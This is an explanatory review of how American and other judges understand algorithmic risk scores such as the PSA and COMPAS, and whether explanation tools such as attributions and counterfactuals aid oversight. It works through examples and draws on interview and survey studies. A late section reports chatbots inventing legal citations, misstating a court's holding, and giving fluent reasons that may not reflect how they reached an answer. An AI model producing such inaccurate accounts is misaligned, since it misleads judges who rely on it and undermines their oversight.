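# Judges' difficulties in understanding algorithms, and whether explanation tools help

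## What judges are shown and what an explanation tool adds

Risk assessment instruments turn facts about a defendant into a score for the chance of some event, such as a new arrest or a missed court date. Many American judges see such a score when deciding whether to release someone before trial, and some see one at sentencing. Under the law, judges do not have to follow the score, and they are often expected to notice when it is wrong. This is called human oversight, and it can work only if judges understand the instruments well enough to tell which scores they should follow. To help them, researchers and regulators have proposed explanation tools, which are software or displays that give reasons for a particular output.

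Much of the evidence concerns the hearing after an arrest. Lovins and Magnuson (2026), in *Evidence to Move Forward*, their study of one instrument in Multnomah County, Oregon, report that over 10 million people are booked into American jails each year. Most of them face a judge within 24 to 36 hours. The judge may have only minutes to hear the charge, listen to the lawyers, and decide whether to release the defendant and on what conditions. In courts that use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial instrument that scores defendants based on nine factors, the judge also has a report with the defendant's scores.

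### From nine facts to a recommendation

Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organization, built the PSA from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions (Severson and Ferguson, *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, 2024). Staff look up the nine factors in existing records, without interviewing the defendant, and software such as the *PSA Scoring App* calculates the scores and prepares the report. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which supports the courts that use the PSA, prohibits scoring by hand (*Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment*, 2022). It also requires every report to show the answers on all nine factors and three separate results, for missed court dates, new arrests, and new arrests for violence.

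Each factor is worth a fixed whole number of points, which depends on the event being predicted. The full list is public in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) and fits in a small table.

| Fact about the defendant | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current charge is violent and defendant is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
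| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either sort | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Missed court date longer ago | 1 | – | – |
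| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, these weights appear to come from a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, with the results rounded to whole numbers.

The software then squeezes the totals into bands. For new arrests, 0 points give a score of 1, and 1 or 2 points a score of 2; the score goes up by one for every two further points, until 9 points or more give a 6. For missed court dates, totals of 0, 1 and 2 give scores of 1, 2 and 3, after which 3 or 4 points make a 4, 5 or 6 points a 5, and the full 7 points a 6. The total for violence becomes a yes-or-no flag, and the flag goes up at 4 points. (Severson and Ferguson have the flag start at 5 in Bernalillo County, New Mexico. Either the county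 departs from the published cut-off or their footnote is a slip.)

To turn the scores into a recommendation, each jurisdiction draws up a grid, or matrix, with one score along each side and a level of supervision in every box. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* assigns this job to a local team that usually includes judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers and jail staff. The team must consider the law, the monitoring the county can afford, and what its members would typically want for people with those scores. APPR keeps detention out of the grid because it thinks judges should consult the grid only after deciding on release. Jurisdictions have not always followed this approach. Some boxes of the Bernalillo grid read "Detain/Max Conditions" until the county relabeled them in 2023, and New Jersey's grid comes with an instruction to recommend no release on a murder charge, whatever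 the scores.

The recommendation is therefore part forecast and part local policy, and the policy part can be large. In Bernalillo County, the grid puts someone with a missed-court score of 2 and a new-arrest score of 4 on the third of four levels of monitoring. In California, the Superior Court of Calaveras County and Calaveras County Probation Department's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* assigns the same scores the lowest level of release. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) write in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* that identical PSA scores may lead to different conditions in different places. A judge who disagrees with a recommendation may be disagreeing with the statistics or with a committee's policy choices, and the report's final line does not separate the two.

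### A 20-year-old with no record

Suppose police in Bernalillo County arrest a 20-year-old for a nonviolent felony. The defendant has no convictions and no other pending charges, and has never missed a court date. The defendant gets 0 points on the missed-court list, which makes the minimum score of 1. The defendant gets 2 points for age on the new-arrest list and no others, which makes a score of 2. There is no violence flag, and even a violent charge would have brought only 3 points, one short of the flag. The county's grid recommends release on the defendant's own recognizance, which means the defendant promises to return to court and is not supervised.

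So a person with a clean record scores above the minimum just for being young. The score of 2 alone gives the judge little help in deciding how worried to be. Severson and Ferguson followed 1,515 released defendants in this box of the grid, and 10.9% had a new arrest before their case ended. In Multnomah County, the rate was 15.7% for everyone with a new-arrest score of 2 and 32.4% for those with the top score of 6.

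People tend to read a five-point scale as five equal slices of risk, according to Partnership on AI's *Requirement 4*, so they would take the top category to mean a chance of 80% or more. On one such instrument, the Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool, only 35% of defendants in the top category missed court or had a new arrest. The Calaveras grid addresses this by printing a percentage next to each score. For example, a new-arrest score of 2 is labeled "85% Likely Arrest Free". This explanation is simple and arguably useful, but the percentage describes a group of people with the same score and cannot be more exact about the individual defendant. It also requires local data, because the rates vary from place to place.

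### Two explanations of the same score

Explanation tools usually go further and try to show how a particular defendant's facts led to the output. Two types of explanation recur in research on risk scores, and the PSA is simple enough that one can work out both by hand.

A feature attribution lists how much each input pushed the score up or down. "Up or down" needs a starting point, and the usual choice is the average defendant. For a score that only adds points, the attribution for each factor is its weight times the difference between the defendant's value and the average value:

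attribution = w × (x − average x)

Severson and Ferguson report how common each factor was among 22,387 released defendants, which lets us calculate the averages for the new-arrest total. For example, about 12.3% were 22 or younger, so the average defendant has 2 × 0.123, or about 0.25, points for age. The 20-year-old has 2 points, so the attribution for age is 2 − 0.25, or +1.75.

| Factor | This defendant's points | County average | Attribution |
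|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 2 | 0.25 | +1.75 |
| Pending charge | 0 | 0.98 | −0.98 |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 0 | 0.88 | −0.88 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 0 | 0.64 | −0.64 |
| Missed court dates, past two years | 0 | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| Prior felony conviction | 0 | 0.39 | −0.39 |
| Prior violent convictions | 0 | 0.37 | −0.37 |
| Total | 2 | 4.07 | −2.07 |

The attributions add up to the difference between this defendant's score and the average score. A judge who reads the table learns that age raised the score and that a clean record lowered it by more.

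The table could mislead in two ways. First, its numbers depend on the chosen starting point. If the defendant is compared with one who has no points, age gets +2 and every other factor gets zero, which better explains why the score is not 1. Second, the table splits up the raw points, but the judge sees a score from 1 to 6. Because the points are grouped into bands, going from 1 point to 2 doesn't change the score, but going from 2 to 3 raises it.

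A counterfactual explanation instead states a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard formula. Let x be the defendant's actual inputs, f the system, and d a measure of distance between two sets of inputs. The explanation is the x′ that minimizes d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′, where y′ is an output other than the actual one. Finding x′ for a complicated model takes a search algorithm, but Yacoby and colleagues had only nine factors, so they had a computer try every combination. They took f to be the whole chain from factors to recommendation, and kept the combinations that were consistent, differed from the real defendant by a single edit, and led to a different recommendation.

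Here is the same exercise for the 20-year-old, using the Bernalillo grid:

- With one prior misdemeanor conviction, the scores would be 2 for missed court and 3 for new arrest, and the recommendation would be monitoring at level 1.
- With one missed court date in the past two years, both scores would be 3, and the recommendation would be level 2.
- With another charge pending, the scores would be 2 and 4, and the recommendation would be level 3.

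The counterfactuals leave out age. If the defendant were 23, the new-arrest score would drop from 2 to 1, but the grid gives the same recommendation for both scores. The attribution puts age at the top because it explains the points, while the counterfactuals explain the recommendation. Both explanations are faithful, in that they correctly report what produced the output, but a judge who saw only one of them would get a rather different idea of whether age mattered.

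The counterfactuals also depend on where the defendant is. In the Calaveras grid, none of these changes moves the 20-year-old off the lowest level, so a tool that searches for single changes would have nothing to display.

Such a list might prompt a judge to ask what a defendant's pending charge is. A pending charge moves the Bernalillo recommendation by three levels because it counts toward both scores, and it counts the same whether the charge is minor or serious. Yacoby and colleagues hoped for reactions of this kind, and also that judges would rely less on a recommendation that changes a lot when the inputs change slightly. The eight judges in their study at first took the hypothetical changes for real ones, then mostly disregarded them.

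### Secrecy, complexity and unfamiliarity

A system is opaque when its users cannot tell how it reaches its output. The owner may keep the workings secret, the workings may be too complex for a person to follow, or the users may never have learned how the system works. These causes call for different remedies.

The PSA is public and simple enough that anyone can read the table of points and redo the sum. The same is true of some other instruments. *Updating the Data* (2026), from the New York City Criminal Justice Agency, describes an interactive online version of the agency's eight-factor assessment that gives the reasoning behind each factor. But a public table does not help a judge who has not studied it. All the judges in the study by Yacoby and colleagues used the PSA in their own courts, yet one objected to a new-arrest score of 2 for a young defendant with no record because there was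 only one charge. The judge seems to have read the score as a description of the present charge rather than a forecast. The judge was unfamiliar with the score, and a sentence of training would address that at least as well as software would.

COMPAS, a proprietary instrument from Equivant (formerly Northpointe), is the best-known case of secrecy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed its use at sentencing, within limits, in the 2016 Loomis ruling. NAPSA, the association of American pretrial services agencies, quotes a complaint by DeMichele and colleagues that the company "refuses to share the factors, weights, scaling, and detailed validations". Complexity may be much less of a problem than secrecy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite outside attempts to reconstruct COMPAS, which suggest that it is close to a weighted sum, though with many more inputs than the PSA. If so, publishing the formula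 would remove most of the difficulty. An explanation tool built without access to the formula would be a poor substitute, because nobody outside the company could check that its explanations were faithful.

A machine-learned model can remain too complex to understand even after full disclosure. A random forest, for instance, combines the answers of many decision trees, each of which splits cases by a long series of yes-or-no questions. Publishing all of the trees would not let a judge see why the forest gave a defendant a high score. Computer scientists developed most explanation tools for this situation. Partnership on AI suggests that a jurisdiction with many inputs might do well to use such a model and add a separate, approximate account of its predictions. However, that account may not match the model, and the judge cannot tell when it doesn't.

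If a court used a language model to assess defendants, the model could be opaque in all three ways. The developer may keep it private, its billions of numerical parameters are unreadable even when public, and few judges have any training in how it works. It also poses a risk that the other systems don't, because it will write fluent reasons for its answer on request, and those reasons may not describe what produced the answer.

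In today's courts, complexity is often not the obstacle to understanding risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most instruments in use are built on older statistical methods, and they found only one real-world application of advanced machine learning in the field, a random forest at the Pennsylvania parole board. Their explanation is plausible. A handful of inputs such as age and criminal history contains few intricate patterns for a more powerful method to find, and the evidence that machine learning predicts crime better is mixed. This should lower expectations for explanation tools somewhat. A good attribution would give the judge otherwise unavailable information about a complex model, but for the PSA it restates a public table for one defendant. That can save time and prevent misreadings, but it adds no new information about the instrument.

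### How often the scores are right

Oversight matters more when there are more mistakes to catch, and these instruments make many. Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments*, reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that accuracy in that review ranged from an AUC of 0.64 to 0.73.

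AUC, or "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen released defendant who went on to miss court has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not, with ties counting as half. A coin toss would get 0.5, and a perfect instrument would get 1. At 0.64, the instrument puts about one such pair in three in the wrong order.

Researchers disagree about whether this is good. Severson and Ferguson follow a convention that labels values from 0.64 to 0.71 "good", while Lovins and Magnuson call roughly the same range "moderate" and note that criminal justice instruments rarely exceed 0.70. In Multnomah County, the PSA scored 0.633 for missed court dates and 0.658 for new arrests. Both figures were below 0.6 in felony cases, where a judge presumably has the most at stake.

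The violence flag did worst, at 0.524. People with the flag had new violent arrests more often than people without it (10.1% against 5.8%), but the flag missed most of the people who later had one. Multnomah County had already decided to leave the flag off the report to avoid giving judges bad information. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, by contrast, the flag raises a defendant's risk level by one. The flag may work better in New Orleans, but the Bernalillo figure was only slightly higher, at 0.571.

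AUC measures only how well an instrument ranks defendants, so an instrument could put them in a sensible order and still overstate everyone's risk. A judge would also want to know about calibration, which is whether, for example, about 10% of the people with a predicted risk of 10% reoffend. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, very few validation studies report it. These studies also have to use people whom judges released, since a defendant in jail cannot miss court. It is much harder to tell how accurate the scores would have been for those who stayed in jail.

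### What an explanation would have to achieve

An override, in which a judge departs from the algorithm's recommendation, is neither good nor bad in itself. Human oversight is supposed to limit overreliance (following the algorithm when it is wrong) without causing too much underreliance (rejecting it when it is right).

A score can be wrong because the records contain an error, such as a conviction that belongs to somebody else. It can also leave out something important. APPR itself gives the example of a person with no criminal history who faces a first-degree violent charge and scores very low. Or the instrument may give a factor more weight than it deserves in this county. But a rearrest alone does not show that a low score was wrong, since about one in nine defendants with an 11% risk will be arrested again.

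Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of 100 recommendations are wrong, and that a judge overrides 10 of the 100 with no ability to tell which are wrong. On average, 2 of these overrides will fix a mistake and 8 will create one, which leaves 26 bad decisions. If an explanation makes the judge more skeptical of all recommendations and the overrides rise to 20, there will be 32 bad decisions on average. If it makes the judge trusting enough to override nothing, there will be only 20, but the judge will no longer be providing any oversight. To improve oversight, an explanation has to lead the judge to override more of the wrong recommendations without a comparable rise in overrides of the right ones. Studies that only measure whether people trust an algorithm more, or agree with it more often, cannot show whether this happens.

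To have that effect, an explanation must be faithful, be clear enough for the judge to grasp in the time available, and contain information relevant to whether this particular recommendation is wrong. The last condition seems to me the hardest to meet, and whether an explanation meets it depends on the type of mistake. An attribution doesn't help with a badly chosen weight, but it can help with errors in the records by showing which entries are most worth checking. It can also help a little with omissions, because a judge who sees what the score already includes is less likely to count a pending charge twice.

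In Bernalillo County, age appears to help predict new arrests a little for people like the 20-year-old. Severson and Ferguson found almost no correlation between age and new arrests there (−0.016) and suggest that the county may need to rescore the factor, which might lead a judge to ignore the 20-year-old's two points. Their tables also allow a closer comparison among defendants with a missed-court score of 1, which means no convictions, no pending charge and no missed dates. Any of them with a new-arrest score of 2 must have got it from age alone. Of these young defendants, 10.9% had a new arrest, against 8.3% of the 2,661 older defendants with equally clean records. The judge would need that comparison to decide what the two points are worth, and neither the attribution nor the counterfactuals contain it.

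## What judges say they find hard: interviews and surveys

Researchers have interviewed and surveyed judges about risk scores, mostly in the United States. The judges complained about much more than opacity, so a clearer explanation of how a score was calculated would address only some of their complaints.

### The judges and their tools

Two groups of researchers studied release before trial. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) mainly finds that judges use scores selectively, citing them when they help and otherwise setting them aside. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, one each in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West. These judges made up 44% of those who handled pretrial hearings there, and each court had a different risk assessment instrument. The interviews were held over video between July 2022 and July 2023 and lasted 52 minutes on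 average. Esthappan also interviewed 46 pretrial officers, prosecutors and public defenders, and spent 50 hours watching hearings in the Midwestern court.

Matthew DeMichele and colleagues at RTI International, a research institute, ran a web survey about the PSA in 30 jurisdictions that had adopted it (*Federal Probation*, 2019). The 42 judges among the respondents were on the whole fairly content with the instrument. *The Intuitive-Override Model* (DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews of 45 to 90 minutes with judges in three cities that adopted the PSA early. Those judges all saw some value in it, but wanted to know more about the defendant and about the instrument.

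The other American studies concern sentencing. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges in five Pennsylvania counties, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. Pruss found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which Pennsylvania had introduced in July 2020.

Virginia has used its Nonviolent Risk Assessment statewide since 2002. It identifies people convicted of drug or property crimes whose low scores make them candidates for alternatives to prison. In the winter of 2017–18, all 161 of the state's circuit court judges received a short anonymous survey by mail, and 85 answered. Most said they took the scores into account, but many had few alternatives to prison to offer. In *Risk and Resources*, Metz, Monahan and colleagues (2019) used 24 interviews to find out why the instrument's influence varied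 so much.

The difficulties judges report in these studies need quite different remedies. The last column of the table is a judgment rather than a finding, because none of the researchers tested an explanation tool on the judges.

| Difficulty | What would remove it | Could an explanation of the score help? |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing that the tool exists | Notice, and a better form | No, the judge would miss the explanation too |
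| Misunderstanding what it predicts | Training, or a clearer label | Yes, though one plain sentence might do |
| Not knowing how it weighs the facts | A public table of points, or an explanation | Yes |
| Doubting the records behind a score | Checking and correcting them | Partly, by showing which entries matter most |
| Doubting that the tool fits local defendants or certain charges | A validation study | No |
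| Lacking facts about the case | Police reports, victims' statements, defense lawyers | A little, by showing what the score leaves out |
| Lacking time | Fewer cases, or earlier reports | Only if it is quicker to read than the file |
| Fearing blame | A change in how the public and the courts hold judges to account | No |
| Having no alternative to jail or prison | Money for local programs | No |
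| Objecting to decisions by formula | Probably nothing technical | No |

### A tool that judges had not noticed

The Pennsylvania instrument adds up points for age, gender, prior convictions, type of offense and juvenile record, to a maximum of 18. Judges never see the total, because the commission took it off the form after more than 100 public comments, nearly all hostile. The form instead has a small box that reads "Additional Information" if the defendant's risk is low or high and "NA" if it is in between. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a presentence report, which is a background investigation by the probation department. The judge has to guess whether the label means that the defendant is unusually safe or unusually dangerous.

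All but two of the 15 judges Pruss interviewed got something wrong about the county's algorithmic tool. Some wrongly thought that it displayed a risk score, that it covered drunk-driving cases, or that a judge had to do something to generate the assessment. Several asked Pruss to show them where on the form the recommendation was. One said they had never known whether it would come by email, on a news blog or as "a winter weather alert". Another phoned a supervising judge during the interview because they could not believe that the county had such a tool.

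The commission had promised six months of training, but its staff said the pandemic had derailed it. More training might not have been enough, given that one judge was attending a virtual judicial education session in the background while talking to Pruss.

Metz and colleagues found that some judges knew nothing about the Virginia instrument's function or its empirical basis, even though it had been in use for well over a decade.

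An explanation tool can't help a judge who doesn't look at the form. A better label would have helped in Pennsylvania, but probably not much, because the tool was meant to change when judges ordered presentence reports, and they didn't want to change that. Some ordered the reports in every trial case, some only in serious cases, and some hardly ever. Nearly half thought the reports unhelpful, often because they could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant might spend that time in jail. One judge refused to keep anyone there for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

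That seems a sensible reason to ignore the recommendation, and it doesn't involve misunderstanding. Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms was not the main cause either. Four of the judges were enthusiastic about other risk instruments, but only one of those four regularly consulted this instrument.

In Virginia, the obstacle was often more practical. Seven in ten judges in the mail survey rated the local alternatives to prison, such as drug treatment, as less than adequate, and three-quarters said that having more such alternatives would change how they sentence. One complained of a thirteen-week wait for a first mental health interview. A judge may therefore understand a low score but have nowhere to send the defendant. Metz and colleagues add that plea agreements also affect sentences, because some judges defer to whatever sentence the prosecutor has negotiated.

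### Asking to see the math

Some judges did want explanations. A Pennsylvania judge who wanted to know how the assessment came about told Pruss, "Show me the math". A judge Esthappan calls Brown said that when the assessment advises against release, he looks for what produced the high score to see whether he agrees. The judges who spoke to DeMichele and colleagues wanted to know how researchers had developed the PSA, where the recommendations came from, and how often they were wrong.

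Brown's question is about a single defendant, and a feature attribution would answer it. The PSA judges mostly asked about the instrument as a whole. They could learn how often it errs from a one-page summary of a validation study, but not from an explanation of one defendant's score.

One judge estimated that judges are right about 50% of the time, the tool about 60%, and the two together about 80%. These figures look like guesses, and DeMichele and colleagues did not measure any of these rates. But a judge who believes them has good reason to override the tool freely, because they imply that adding the judge's view raises accuracy from 60% to 80%. Another judge said it was difficult to release someone on a felony burglary charge when data from a million cases "say that this person isn't coming back with another burglary". Data about groups cannot show whether a particular person will reoffend.

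A third judge asked for the share of people with a given score who come back to court, which is quite easy to supply. The Calaveras grid prints a percentage of this sort next to each score. Judges otherwise disagreed about what they wanted to see. In Pennsylvania, one would have preferred the words "high", "moderate" and "low", another wanted information only about low-risk defendants, and another only about high-risk ones. Over half would have liked something different from what they got. Some requests went beyond prediction, such as wanting to know which sentences reduce reoffending. A risk score doesn't contain that information, so no explanation of the score can provide it.

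Knowing how a score was produced can also make a judge less willing to follow it. Judge Garcia, another of Esthappan's interviewees, described a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack. The score was high, and pretrial staff recommended the strictest conditions. Garcia rejected the recommendation because she already knew what an attribution would have shown her, that the score rested on a long criminal history.

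Whether Garcia was right depends partly on how the instrument treats age. The PSA gives a 62-year-old and a 23-year-old with the same record the same score. The Pennsylvania tool gives its youngest defendants 5 points and those over 49 none. Her objection would have some merit under the PSA, but under the Pennsylvania tool she might be giving credit for age twice. A judge has to know how the tool weights the facts, as well as which facts it counts, to tell which is happening.

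### Doubts about the data

Three of the four courts in Esthappan's study had instruments that used defendants' interview answers. Judge Williams pointed out that the answers might be untrue and that the criminal history might be incomplete. She also worried about giving too much weight to unemployment or an unfinished education, which are more common in some groups and do not make a person dangerous. Many judges questioned high scores that came from old convictions, which they saw as a possible stand-in for race or poverty.

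An attribution could help with the first of these worries. If one doubtful entry accounts for most of a high score, the judge can ask the lawyers about only that entry. Attribution helps much less with bias. The tool can show that prior convictions added three points, but not whether the police would have stopped the same person in a different neighborhood.

The judges disagreed about how serious the bias was. Most of the judges DeMichele and colleagues interviewed thought the PSA would reduce disparities or leave them unchanged, because it does not use race. One recalled that before the PSA the court had considered jobs and community ties, which counted against poor and homeless defendants. Another distrusted criminal records because the police stop and search men of color more often. These judges had much the same information about the PSA but drew different conclusions, so explaining its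 inputs more fully would probably not have settled their disagreement.

It would correct some factual errors. For example, one judge in Pennsylvania believed the state's tool was biased in favor of sex offenders, which Pruss says is untrue.

One PSA judge accepted that the factors were predictive in general but questioned whether research from elsewhere applied locally, and wanted a validation with local data. This request is reasonable because the PSA's accuracy figures differ so much between places and types of case. Judges in Esthappan's Southern county were the most skeptical of the four groups, and they were also largely unfamiliar with the pretrial officers who prepared their scores. Judges elsewhere had closer relationships with their pretrial officers. If trust in a score depends on trust in the person who compiled it, meeting that person might help more than seeing an explanation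 on a display.

### Facts outside the score

The facts that judges consider important also differ from the factors that risk instruments use. The *Federal Probation* survey asked judges how important various facts were to the decision to release or detain. The table compares their answers with the PSA's list of factors.

| Fact | Judges who call it very or extremely important | Role in the PSA |
|---|---|---|
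| Pending charges | 100% | Adds points to all three results |
| Criminal history | 88% | Adds points to all three results |
| Weapon | 88% | None |
| Current charge | 85% | Adds points to the violence total, if the charge is violent |
| Missed court dates | 83% | Adds points to two results |
| Injury to the victim | 75% | None |
| Defendant's mental condition | 63% | None |
| Defendant's age | 40% | Adds points for new arrests, and for violence if the charge is violent |

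Judges and algorithms treat the defendant's record similarly but differ on the alleged crime and the defendant's age. Most judges apparently would not give age much weight.

In the interviews, judges gave examples of facts that the PSA misses. In domestic violence cases, several wanted the police report, the victim's statement, any history of abuse, and an assessment of the risk that the defendant would kill the victim. They would consider an override if the victim was afraid. Another judge mentioned people who are repeatedly brought to court on public nuisance charges. These people score very high because they often miss court, and the recommendation is to hold them, which the judge thought counterproductive.

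Esthappan observed one such override. Garcia had said in her interview that the score did not account for extended magazines, which let a gun hold more ammunition than usual. Some months later, she heard the case of a defendant charged with felony battery involving an extended magazine. The public defender cited the defendant's low score in arguing for release, but Garcia interrupted and ordered detention, saying the nature of the charge outweighed the score.

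An explanation could help here by making clear what the score leaves out. An ordinary attribution lists only the inputs the instrument uses, so a judge would have to notice that the weapon was missing. A short note such as "this score does not consider weapons or injuries" would be better, but the judge would still not know what to do about the omission. The missing fact may be a real gap in the score, as a victim's fear surely is in some cases. Or it may make the crime look more serious without making a new one more likely, and then overriding the score because of it adds an error. Neither the judge's sense of seriousness nor anything in the score distinguishes the two cases.

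Judges sometimes lack facts because the defendant has no lawyer to supply them. Judges in three of Esthappan's four counties said a shortage of public defenders often left defendants without a lawyer. Before the hearing, the judge has only the police account of the arrest. Judge Clark worried about people who had to represent themselves. They need a lawyer because a judge may not advise them.

### Too little time

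Court staff and lawyers told Esthappan that a pretrial hearing takes from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, most commonly five minutes. Judge Smith gets the reports as the clerk calls the case. With so little time, a single number is attractive, and 45% of the judges in the *Federal Probation* survey named time efficiency as a strength of the PSA.

Judge Brown likes to find out why a score is high. But he also said that the score is most useful when he has just run into court without preparing. He then opens the file and goes straight to the number, and would have no time to read an explanation. This is worrying for human oversight, because he relies on the score most when he is least able to check it.

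An explanation can save a judge time or take up more of it, depending on what it replaces. A line naming the two facts that contributed most to a score could spare the judge a search through the file, while a full table of attributions is one more page to read. Judge Williams finds very high and very low scores useful and pays little attention to those in the middle. That shortcut may be a fair use of limited time, but a middling score is also useful information, because it means the record gives no strong reason to treat this defendant differently from the average one.

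The Virginia survey gives some idea of how judges feel about extra work. Two-thirds opposed a rule that would make them write down a reason whenever they refused an alternative sentence to a low-risk offender, although six in ten thought it would lead to more alternative sentences. One judge estimated that each explanation would take three to ten minutes and called this a drag on the criminal docket.

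### Blame and cover

A judge who releases a defendant may end up in the news if that person then hurts someone, but nobody will ever know if a judge detains a person who would have caused no trouble. Judges in Esthappan's Southern county had a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making any decision that might put them in the next day's paper. Judges in that county and the Western one also had to stand for reelection.

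Better understanding does not remove this fear, because many bad outcomes still happen even when the scores are accurate. A judge who released 100 defendants like the 20-year-old in Bernalillo County could expect about 11 new arrests, any of which could become a news story.

The score can, however, give the judge some protection. Most of the hearings Esthappan watched began with a statement that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the day's decisions. Judges who went against the score usually said they were doing so "despite" it and briefly mentioned the gravity of the case. Judge Hall acknowledged that when a victim wants the defendant locked up and the judge does not, the judge tells the courtroom that the score points toward release.

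Judge Miller had a more principled version. Miller said that a judge who is going to release someone without conditions anyway should follow the assessment, because it rests on far more data than a gut feeling. For other cases, Miller compared it to the lines on a highway, which a driver sometimes has to cross. But if judges consult the score mainly when they already mean to release someone, it will seldom change a decision. Some PSA judges said they used the tool mostly to confirm what they had already decided, though they warmly recommended it for younger colleagues.

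Esthappan concludes that selective use of scores mainly lends authority to punitive decisions. Judges' incentives partly support this, since no one holds them to account for being too harsh. But some of the examples don't fit the conclusion. Hall was describing a lenient decision, and so was Garcia when she dismissed the 62-year-old's high score. The interviews are fairly good evidence that judges cite scores when it suits them, but it would take court records to show how often this leads to detention and how often to release.

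Selective use creates two problems for explanation tools. First, an outside observer can't tell an override made out of fear from one that catches a mistake. Second, an explanation gives the judge more to cite. Given a list of factors, a judge who prefers release can mention the clean record, and one who prefers detention can mention the pending charge. The explanation would make the decision sound better reasoned without changing it. No judge in these studies described using an explanation this way, but several use scores in a similar way.

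Some judges objected to deciding by formula at all. About half of those in Pennsylvania worried that the tool ignored the defendant's humanity, and one began the interview by saying they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". In the *Federal Probation* survey, 29% of judges listed loss of discretion among the PSA's weaknesses, even though the PSA is only advisory. A judge with this objection may understand the score well. Most of the skeptics in Pennsylvania also said they wanted more data at sentencing, so they rarely objected to statistics as such.

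### Judges and language models

Newer studies have asked judges about AI more broadly. Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025), in *Interacting with AI at Work*, held three one-hour focus groups with 12 UK judges, including five Supreme Court justices. Much of the discussion was about chatbots and document summaries. The judges saw many possible uses, including routine administration, small claims and sentencing suggestions, but several had tried the tools and found them alarming.

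Chatbots pose nearly the opposite problem from risk scores. A risk score is a number without reasons, whereas a chatbot gives as many reasons as a judge could want, some of them false. One judge asked a chatbot about a point of law, already knowing which case held the answer. The chatbot found the right case and borrowed its language, but it invented citations and gave the opposite of what the court had decided. The judge noticed only because the case was familiar. Another judge tried Microsoft's Copilot on a group of documents and would not trust it to summarize unfamiliar material. These accounts suggest that judges can catch the errors only where they least need the help. The tools dated from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may well make fewer such mistakes, but rarer mistakes in equally fluent prose could be harder to spot.

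One judge wanted a system trained on authoritative sources, with references that link directly to the genuine judgment or statute. Such references let a judge check an answer without knowing anything about the model, which may be more useful for legal research than an explanation of how the model arrived at the answer. Checking takes time, however, and the judges said they must check everything that goes out in their name because they are personally responsible for it. They also feared that colleagues who rely on summaries would stop reading the documents and eventually lose the skill to question the summaries.

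*AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, a book chapter by the same researchers, reports on the same focus groups of 12 judges, so it should not count as further evidence. It adds one judge's remark, left out of the first report, that a system working on a predictive basis is not reasoning in the way that reaching a judgment requires. An explanation in good legal prose would not answer this objection, because the judge doubts that such prose reflects any reasoning.

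For *Cui bono?* (2024), Dhungel and Heine conducted 20 in-depth interviews in Germany about how judges expected AI to enter the courts by 2040. Opinions differed on whether AI would affect judicial independence, and on whether a machine's decision should prevail if it were better than a judge's. Overall, opinions tended to be favorable. Because the questions were about the future, the answers are better evidence of judges' attitudes than of difficulties with tools already in use.

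### What judges say about following scores

Judges in different places seem to say very different things about how much the scores matter to them, partly because they were asked different questions.

| Judges | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 42 judges with the PSA | How often do you agree with the recommendation? | Often 63%, sometimes 37%, always 0% |
| The same 42 | How often does the PSA inform your decision? | Always 31%, often 48%, sometimes 19%, rarely 2% |
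| 85 judges in Virginia | How often do you consider the result? | Always or almost always, about half; usually, about a third |
| 15 judges in Pennsylvania | Do you consult the tool? | Two did so regularly, and neither recalled it affecting a decision to order a report |

A judge can consider a score, or let it inform a decision, and still decide the other way. In the *Federal Probation* survey, 79% of judges said the PSA always or often informed their decisions. The survey did not cover how often they followed its recommendations, although Esthappan's summary says that 79% always or often made decisions consistent with them. In Virginia, most judges said they at least usually considered the result, but only 42% of low-scoring offenders received an alternative sentence in 2016.

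Even so, the contrast between the PSA and the Pennsylvania tool is too large for wording to explain. It makes sense because the PSA is used for a decision that judges must make within minutes, while the Pennsylvania tool was used to suggest ordering a report that many judges did not want.

The samples are also likely to make the tools, or judges' understanding of them, look better than they are. The foundation behind the PSA supplied the contacts for the *Federal Probation* survey and sent one of the reminders, and more than half of the respondents worked in places that had used the PSA for a year or less. Pruss approached 86 judges and interviewed 15. Some declined because they knew nothing about the instrument, so ignorance of it is probably more common in Pennsylvania than the interviews suggest. A newer national survey, *Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of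 risk assessments in pretrial decision-making*, examines why judges may not follow pretrial scores, but only 8.3% of its 146 respondents were judges.

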